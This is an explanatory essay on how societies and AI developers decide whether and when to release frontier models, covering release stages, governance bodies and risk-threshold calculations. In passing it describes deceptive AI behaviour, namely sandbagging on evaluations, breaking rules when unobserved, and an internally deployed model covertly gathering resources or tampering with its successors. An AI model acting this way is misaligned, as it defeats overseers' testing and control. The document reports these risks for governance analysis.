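# Can societies decide correctly and in time whether to release advanced AI?

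## What is decided when an AI model is released, and who decides

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a working program. Once a company has trained a model, it has to decide whether to keep it for its own staff, open it to a few chosen organisations, sell access to anyone with an account, or publish the weights for download. Release means making the model available to people outside the developer, even if only to a few partner firms. This is a commercial decision for most software, but for the most capable AI models it has also become a public matter, because a model that can find security holes in a hospital's network could be used by either the hospital or a thief.

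Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, describes them in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models surpass it. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

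### Testing before release

Before a release, the developer tries to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means is the model's ability. To measure it, testers score the model on tasks in biology, chemistry, hacking or AI research, or they run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model unusually skilled at breaking into software. Participants worked on a virology protocol, some with a version of the model that lacked the usual safety filters, some with an older model, and some with no AI.

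In practice, a model's motive means its observed tendencies. Testers stage situations, called honeypots, in which the model could break a rule and nobody seems to be looking, and they record what it does. Opportunity means what the model could reach and whether monitoring would catch it. Red teams, whose job is to attack the safeguards, also try to phrase forbidden requests so that the model answers them.

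All this evidence has gaps. A model may score low on purpose (sandbagging), and the time for testing can be short. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. The outside evaluator METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, although OpenAI's own tests may have run longer. The scores also don't settle the decision, which is not a simple yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may warrant different forms of release.

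### The scale of release

The usual scale for describing release comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which places systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Staged release is better understood as movement along the scale than as a single level, because the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, and studying the possible harms between releases.

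For the question of who can do what, most of the difference lies between four steps.

| Step | Who gains access | What the developer can undo | What the developer can still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated systems | The access itself, at any time; not a theft of the weights or damage already done | All use, if it keeps logs and reads them |
| Trusted partners | A few chosen organisations, usually on the developer's servers | Each partner's access; not what partners have learnt or passed on | Activity on its servers; not shared passwords or screens |
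| Hosted access for all | Anyone with an account | Access for one user or for everyone; not the outputs that users have kept | Requests and outputs; not what users do with them |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files and has the hardware | Nothing, since the copies stay where they are | Almost nothing once a copy runs on someone else's machine |

The widest gap is between hosted access and open weights. A developer that discovers a dangerous use of a hosted model can block it for every user the next day. According to an analysis in Just Security, someone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions or modify it for malicious purposes. The developer's lack of control also attracts many honest users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy, freedom to adapt the model, and a version that doesn't depend on an outside supplier as benefits.

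They also distinguish release from access. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight specialised chips that together cost about $200,000, not counting servers, so most people who could download the model could not run it on their own machines. Hardware limits access only weakly, though, because some of the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its large one run on a personal computer.

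Models also move along the scale without anyone deciding that they should. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others whom it approved case by case. The weights leaked within about a week, "predictably" according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). A developer can keep to a staged release plan only while the weights stay secure.

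### Risk without release

Internal use is safer than wider release in one respect, since the developer can switch the model off. But a company that withholds a model usually goes on using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

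Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for concern about models in internal use. Such a model often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and few outsiders have examined it. It tends to be more capable than anything on sale, and staff may work with versions that lack safety filters. An employee could use the model for an attack, or copy the weights and pass them on, which would move it from one end of the scale to the other without any decision to release it. The model could also tamper with the code or data that go into its successors. Stix and colleagues examine that possibility in the most depth. They warn that a system that covertly pursues its own goals could, once a company has put it to work on AI research, gather resources for some time before anyone noticed. They also warn that, even if no model misbehaves, a company whose systems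 speed up its own research could accumulate power unseen by any democratic institution.

These are scenarios that outsiders can hardly check, because policymakers and the public see little of what companies do with unreleased models, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues. Delaney and colleagues think outside hackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, so the common fear that it would be easier deserves less weight.

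California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers more than public release. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a developer therefore has to set out its risk assessments and safeguards before using a frontier model extensively within the company, as well as before deploying one publicly.

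### Who can say yes or no

Only someone who holds a model's weights can release it. Everyone else can at most forbid the release, delay it, or change the holders' minds.

The developer's management decides first, choosing the date, the form of access and the safeguards. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, Tam describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and says the bills to require evaluation before deployment had not yet become law. Management can also hold a model back. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

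The board of directors can replace senior executives, which gives it final authority within the company. But many directors work part-time and rely on management for information, as *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out. Under the Delaware Attorney General's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require measures up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release (Delaware News, 2025). The group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses a related term that bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it can "request delays" but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee requires measures in practice or only requests them. At Anthropic, the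 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, gained the power in April 2026 to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

Outside evaluators supply findings, and their influence depends on how much access the developer gives them and whether anyone has promised to act on the results. Schuett and colleagues make the same point about ethics boards, whose influence depends on whether their decisions are binding. They cite Axon, a maker of police equipment, which announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which was the strongest action they could take.

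Governments have more force but, in the United States, few powers made for this purpose. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary form of pre-release review, meaning examination by an outside body before release. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and section 3(c) rules out reading this as authority for a mandatory licence. Practice may differ from the text, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had still not published its framework by mid-October. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article,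 so the two count as one critic.)

State law mostly requires disclosure. A developer in California must publish a transparency report at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review, but does not need anyone's approval to deploy. In November 2026, state officials proposed that California be able to order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, a power it does not have today, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). A business leaders' group was asking for similar authority at the federal level that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

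Once somebody brings a case, a court can suspend or uphold a government's order. Under the Californian proposal, a developer could ask for a temporary injunction while the halt stayed in force. An American court might also have to decide whether the First Amendment's protection of speech allows compulsory approval of models at all. Cloud hosts, the companies that rent out computing power, can refuse to run a model. This shuts out users who lack their own hardware, but hosts cannot stop someone from running a copy on a private machine.

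### Four tests of a decision

Because so many parties are involved, judging whether society decided well requires asking separately whether the decision was correct, timely, collective and effective.

A decision is correct if it fits the evidence available at the time. Wrongful release means releasing a model that, on that evidence, the developer should have withheld. A reckless release is therefore wrongful even if it happens to hurt nobody. Wrongful withholding means withholding a model that the developer should have released. This also harms people, for example by leaving open security holes in a hospital's systems that the model could have helped fix. A decision is timely if it comes while it can still change what happens. Once a model's weights have been public for a month, even a careful decision to withhold them comes too late.

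Whether a decision is collective depends on whose judgment counts. Companies' talk of "democratising AI" can obscure this because the phrase has several meanings. Seger and colleagues found four: more people use AI, more people help to build it, more people share the profits, or more people have influence over decisions about all of these. The first three concern access, and only the last concerns control. Emad Mostaque, as head of Stability AI, objected to leaving powerful technology with "a centralised, unelected entity" and gave this as a reason for publishing the company's models. Publication greatly widened access, but the developer still made that decision. A public with control could also choose to restrict access, as it does with some medicines. It might let only a few licensed laboratories use a model that discovers drugs but could also design poisons, while making the drugs available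 to everyone.

On this account, a collective process gives a decision legitimacy, meaning that even people who dislike the decision accept that it was made fairly. It does not guarantee that the decision is right. The methods also differ in strength. Open consultations hear only from people who choose to take part, while an assembly drawn by lot has a better claim to represent the wider population. Legislatures have established authority, but only within their jurisdictions.

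Borders affect whether a decision binds everyone who could release a model, and so whether it is effective. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones artistic styles, because malicious people might use the images to mislead viewers. Within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, and then published the code. Google's caution may well have been correct, but it delayed the technique by less than two weeks.

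A hypothetical case shows how a decision can pass some of the four tests and not others. Larch, a developer, builds a model that finds 40 dangerous flaws in the software of municipal water pumps. The pump makers can repair four a week, so they need ten weeks. Larch takes its results to the national regulator, which picks 100 residents by lot and lets them question engineers, Larch's staff and the businesses that want the model now. The panel decides that the pump makers should have the model at once and everyone else in ten weeks, and Larch complies. The decision is correct on the evidence because the possible harm is grave and the wait is short, timely because it was made before anyone outside Larch had used the model, and collective because people who drink the water made it. After four weeks, a developer in another country, outside the regulator's authority, publishes the weights of a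 model with the same skill. The pump makers have repaired only 16 flaws by then, and anyone with a copy of the new model can use it to find the other 24.

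## What makes a decision to release correct

Most releases are harder to judge than the one in the Larch case, and a developer can err by wrongful release or wrongful withholding. People notice wrongful release more readily. A release that ends badly leaves victims whom a newspaper can interview, but the patients or engineers whom a withheld model would have helped may never learn that it existed. An official who fears blame therefore has more reason to avoid wrongful release than wrongful withholding.

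### Good decisions and lucky ones

A release that turns out well may still have been a mistake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recalls the first test of a nuclear weapon, in July 1945. Physicists on the project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know that. The report he quotes dates from 1946, so it is only indirect evidence of what they believed on the day. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources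 on its own, and added that the risks needed further research.

Neither example proves that anyone was reckless. A small risk of catastrophe can be worth taking, depending on how small it is and how much there is to gain. But a record without disasters is also weak evidence that a developer's releases were correct. A developer that released ten models, each with a 5% chance of disaster, would have about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. If 5% was too much to risk, all ten releases were wrong, even if no disaster followed.

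### A threshold for the risk

How much risk is too much? Suppose that a release can only go well or badly. If it goes well, the world gains an amount B compared with never releasing the model, and if it goes badly, the world loses an amount L. Write p for the probability that it goes badly. The expected gain from releasing is (1 − p) × B − p × L. This is positive when B is larger than p × (B + L), so releasing beats never releasing when

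p < B / (B + L).

Two regulators who have read the same test results can agree that the probability of disaster is 5% and still vote differently on release. One thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a success would be good. With B = 1 and L = 99, her threshold is 1%, and the release has an expected value of 0.95 − 4.95 = −4, so she votes to withhold the model. The other thinks a disaster would be only nine times as bad. With B = 1 and L = 9, his threshold is 10%, and the same release has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.5, so he votes to release it. More testing would make them agree only if it moved the probability below 1% or above 10%. Between those figures, their votes differ because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with the benefit of success, which a hacking test doesn't measure.

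The formula requires a value for p, and Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable one for new AI models. For a single decision, someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should act as if it were 5%, so this uncertainty is not by itself a reason for caution.

The threshold for acceptable risk can be very low when the benefit is trivial. The mathematician Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years to live would be risking about 21 million minutes to save five, so the threshold is roughly one in four million. The 1% risk is about 40,000 times higher.

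Some people simply name the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his at a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, reasoning that AI might also save humanity from other dangers. He called such a number a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If each of 35 releases carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving them all. To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry only about 0.06%. A developer therefore can't tell from its own model alone whether it is within the limit.

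### Forty years against 1,400

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned for decades that AI could end humanity, gives a much higher threshold in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He declines to define superintelligence exactly, but it is roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Never launching it would not be safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing.

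His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, compares launching at once with never launching. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%. This is the B/(B + L) threshold again, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 20/60, or about 33%.

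Bostrom also gives a general formula for the tolerable risk, 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m0 and m1, and the corresponding qualities of life are q0 and q1. If life after the launch lasted 60 years and were twice as good, the tolerable risk would be about 67%.

These percentages don't apply to a company deciding whether to sell a better coding model, because it can't claim that the model would give each person on Earth 1,360 extra years of life. Even for superintelligence, the result depends on several premises that critics have disputed and Bostrom has partly given up.

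Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this very uncharacteristic of a writer whose earlier work emphasised people in the far future. He quotes an older, conservative estimate of Bostrom's that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth, about 1.25 million for each person alive now. If each of them would live 73 years with or without superintelligence, but not at all if humanity went extinct, counting them lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to about 1 in 67,000. But if a launch would extend their lives to 1,400 years as well, and nothing else could, the tolerable risk is about 95%. The case for caution on behalf of future people therefore depends heavily on whether a later generation could launch at lower risk.

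In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that living people care about the future too, since they want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a faint chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view to be correct all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a better view and is worth working out by itself. He added that voters and governments also care more about living citizens than about people in future millennia. A reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right to the extent that waiting would help, because even a modest weight on so many future people can then outweigh the gains to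 those alive now.

Barnett (2026) defends the narrower focus in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He argues for speed because of the medicine and prosperity AI could bring to billions of people alive today. In his experience, hardly anyone outside debates about AI asks for a decision to be justified by its effects over billions of years.

The model also counts every year of life equally, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and in later versions of the model he gives extra years less and less weight. Using the rate of decline he takes from health economics would lower the simple model's 97% to about 93% and its 33% to about 26%. A stronger objection is that a life is more or less complete at about 70. Bostrom grants that this would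 justify much longer delays, but he rejects it. He thinks people find extra years unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

Adding up years also means choosing to count a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain. Bostrom notes that the two are equivalent if one reads the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. Anyone who thinks one is morally worse than the other has a reason to distrust the sum.

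Finally, the model allows only two options, release now or never. Bostrom drops this premise in the rest of the paper, and the best course is then often to wait for months or a few years while safety improves. Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. If medicine raised the average remaining lifetime from 40 years to 200, the tolerable risk would fall to 86%, and if it raised it to 1,400 years, superintelligence would add no extra years of life to justify the risk.

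Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. The 97% is the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, which is a weaker claim than that anyone should accept such a risk. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it under challenge. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper in that way. His disclaimer is clear enough, but the paper ends with hedged advice, a "possible practical upshot", which is to move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before full deployment. This advice relies on the later models rather than on the 97%.

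### When the benefit is wealth

Economic growth is a more common argument for releasing AI than a 1,400-year life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction growth could justify. He supposes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, and that each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to find out which assumptions matter.

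Society has to choose how long to run the AI. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no more than the growth rate. Jones expresses the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption. Americans' choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and their average consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple is around six. With 10% growth, society should start if the yearly risk is 1%, because that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. It should never start if the risk is 2%, which is equivalent to losing 12%.

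Once society has started, it should eventually stop, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. In the 1% case, the stopping point comes when the multiple reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists call γ and which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as a person consumes more.

If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Life then gains value so slowly that consumption has to rise 55-fold before society stops. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. In an account by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research,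 Jones calls the one-in-three result surprising. It follows from a formula, and nobody has surveyed people to see whether they would accept that risk for that gain.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if 1% of people would die each year without AI.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
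|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Halving the death rate justifies much more, because avoiding cancer and avoiding an AI catastrophe provide the same kind of good, more years of life. Jones (2025) explains the contrast with wealth in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by noting that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

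Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than the figures of 4% and 97% suggest. In both models, large risks are worth taking if AI lengthens life a great deal. In Jones's, only small risks are worth taking if AI merely makes people richer, unless utility is close to logarithmic. So much of the argument over a real release should be about what the AI would do for health. A developer that cites cures for cancer should have to show that this particular release would bring them nearer, and that giving the AI only to medical researchers would not do as well.

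If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, Jones finds that the tolerable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to future generations, since there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the tolerable risk above 90%, because those generations would live longer too. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

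He also leaves out spending to make AI safer, which he takes up in his later work. There he runs ten million simulations in which the initial risk ranges from 0 to 2% and the effectiveness of safety spending varies widely. The best level of spending averages about 8% of GDP, even if people care only about themselves. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. When spending can reduce the risk, though, releasing a model whose danger is below the threshold may still be wrong, because a safer release would have been better.

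### Whether the people at risk must have a say

These thresholds all assume a single planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses, but individuals would choose different thresholds. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone 20 more years. A woman of 80 with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 20/28, or 71%. Her grandson, who has 60 years left, should accept no more than 20/80, or 25%. At a risk of 50%, the launch raises her life expectancy and lowers his. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour earlier dates, though he adds that a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandson's sake. Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes have more reason to gamble on growth than the rich do.

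On an outcome-based view, a decision is correct if it has the best expected consequences, whoever makes it. A reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that this gets the surgery comparison backwards, because a planner decides on the operation without regard to the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. Similarly, one can analyse what a launch would do for people without settling who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it leaves open whether a company that relied on the analysis to launch without asking anyone would have acted wrongly.

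On a consent-based view it would have, even if the odds were good. Häggström notes that the taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model might put at risk. In medicine, a doctor needs the patient's informed consent even for an operation that would clearly help. Häggström doubts that this standard can apply unchanged to releasing AI, and cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't, some people bear a risk they can't opt out of, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent.

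Häggström proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. This standard is weaker than the doctor's, because the launch could go ahead even if the grandson voted against it. No institution could hold such a vote today, so in practice the proposal is a ban for now. But the people who would die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured have not consented to waiting. A defender of consent can reply that creating a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one, as many people believe, but that difference doesn't matter on the outcome-based view.

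The two views are closer on where B and L come from. B and L are judgments of how good or bad an outcome would be for people, and tests of a model can't supply them. Häggström thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, but he cites no survey. Bostrom takes his figure for how people value extra years from health research, which didn't involve risks to the whole species. A planner who never asks the public would have very little evidence for choosing between a threshold of 1% and one of 97%, which is a serious fault even if only outcomes matter.

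## When is the right time to decide

A release can pass the threshold test and still come too early, because most developers can wait, and a few months of safety work may make a later release better than releasing now or never. Somebody then has to choose when to stop waiting. A government that bans a model because of a rumour has decided too early, before anyone has the evidence to tell a good choice from a bad one. If it spends three months studying a model whose weights leaked in the second week, it will decide too late to prevent the release.

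### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar problem, whether to build on wild land or preserve it. A community that preserves the land can still build there in ten years, but one that builds can't get the wilderness back. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, the freedom to act on that knowledge has a value of its own. Economists call this option value, and because of it an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one.

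Publishing a model's weights is like building on the land. Suppose that publication has a 5% chance of going badly, with a benefit of B = 10 if it goes well and a loss of L = 90 if it goes badly. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Suppose instead that the developer waits six months, which lowers the value by 0.6, and that outside testers can tell by then whether the model is dangerous. If the developer publishes only a safe model, the expected value rises to 0.95 × 10 − 0.6 = 8.9. It would still be 6.65 if the testers recognised only half of all dangerous models and never rejected a safe one. But if the developer meant to publish whatever the testers found, waiting would reduce the expected value from 5 to 4.4.

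People also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) weighs learning by doing, which is risky when the technology cannot be reversed, against learning by waiting, which takes time. It recommends an adaptive speed limit on the technology. Hosted access allows some of both kinds of learning, because users show the developer what its testers missed and the developer can still shut the service down.

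In 2023, prominent public figures asked in an open letter for a pause in "giant AI experiments". *Technology Speed Limits* calls the request premature in hindsight, because later, more powerful systems taught people a great deal and did not cause significant harm. The lack of harm is weak evidence for this, as it was with the first nuclear test. The lost learning is a better objection to the pause, which would have stopped researchers from studying the systems that came next.

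### Too early to know, too late to change

The option to withdraw a service loses value as people come to depend on the service. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but doesn't know which effects to worry about. By the time the harm is clear, people's jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people could easily correct later.

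A hospital that has used a hosted model for a month can return to its old procedures in a day. After three years, when it has reorganised its night shifts around the model, switching the model off could endanger patients.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of more than 100 experts led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), applies a similar idea to AI under the name "evidence dilemma". In the law firm Wiggin's summary, the technology advances rapidly while evidence about new risks and remedies emerges slowly. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may hold back innovation or entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for enough evidence may intervene too late.

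The dilemma is less severe for some measures than for others. A ban based on a mistaken fear deprives people of a useful model. A requirement to record accidents does much less harm if the fear is mistaken, and the records help show whether it is.

### A model that gets safer every month

How long a developer should wait depends on how fast the risk falls and how much benefit is lost by waiting. Suppose a model has a 5% risk of disaster today and safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate of 10% a month, so after t months it is 5% × e^(−0.1t). Let B = 10 and L = 90 again, and suppose each month of delay loses 0.1 in benefits.

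In the first month, waiting lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. The difference in value between a success and a disaster is B + L = 100, so the reduction is worth about 0.5, five times the loss from a month's delay. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. At a risk of 1%, another month removes only about a tenth of a percentage point, worth 0.1, which just offsets the loss from the delay. The developer should release the model then, after ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 months.

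Releasing the model at once has an expected value of +5, while releasing it after 16 months has an expected value of 10 − 1 − 1.6 = +7.4. The regulator with the 10% threshold is therefore right that releasing it is better than withholding it for good, but he would be wrong to vote for release today. His colleague with the 1% threshold, for whom B = 1 and L = 99, should still vote to withhold it permanently, because ten months of delay would use up the whole benefit as she values it and the risk would still be nearly 2%.

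If safety progresses at a monthly rate r and the loss from a month of delay is c, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to c / (r × (B + L)). Changing r or c can change this threshold a great deal.

| Monthly fall in risk | Cost of a month's delay | Risk at which to release | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 16 months |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 6 months |
| 5% | 0.1 | 2% | 18 months |
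| 2% | 0.1 | 5% | None |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2% | 9 months |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | None |

If safety work is somewhat slower, the best wait lengthens from 16 months to 18. But if it progresses at only 2% a month, the first month's progress is worth no more than what is lost by waiting that month, so the developer should release immediately. On this calculation, a developer that would do no useful safety work during a delay has no reason to delay.

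Delaying a model's public release can allow safety work outside the company, because defenders with early access can use the model to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview this way ahead of its public release. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the AI research institute Epoch AI, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model. The timing alone doesn't prove that the model found them all, and disclosing a flaw doesn't repair it.

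### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom does the same kind of calculation for superintelligence, counting the deaths of people now alive as the harm from delay. His go/no-go model, with its 97% threshold, did not include the option to wait. In the next version, the risk of a fatal launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, and he calculates which launch date maximizes people's expected years of life.

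| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
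| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of people die each year without superintelligence. At a 50% risk, half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of living to benefit by about 1.25 percentage points. Safety progress of 1% a year cuts the risk by only half a point, which is less than the loss from waiting. Progress of 10% cuts it by five points, so waiting is better. At 99%, one year removes nearly all the risk, and waiting longer would reduce it very little.

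The best launch date still carries substantial risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the launch should come once the risk has fallen to about 19% under Bostrom's formula, because by then the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the further reduction in risk.

When safety work is slow, the best launch date depends almost entirely on disputed moral assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 50% a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 3.9 years. It stays at 3.9 if he discounts future years by 3% a year, falls to 3.2 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and is 3.6 if he then gives extra years of life diminishing value. With progress of only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch now under the original assumptions. Adding the same changes in the same order shifts it to waiting 29 years, then to launching now, and then to waiting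 4.4 years.

### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

Researchers learn more from a system they can examine than from one that nobody has built, so a constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to build a deployable system from any pause before full deployment. He expects safety progress to be rapid in the first months of the pause and then to slow.

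In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause lasts about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and 2.2 years if it would carry an 80% risk. If the decision-maker can also bring the system forward, it is best in the 20% case to skip the five years altogether and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, but hurrying doesn't help in the 80% case.

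He condenses this into "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes and does not measure, and on where the danger lies. In these models, the new system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, although in one variation near-finished systems raise the ordinary death rate. In practice, though, a company that hurries to build such a system and then pauses would have a very capable model in internal use, with the risks of theft and misbehaviour.

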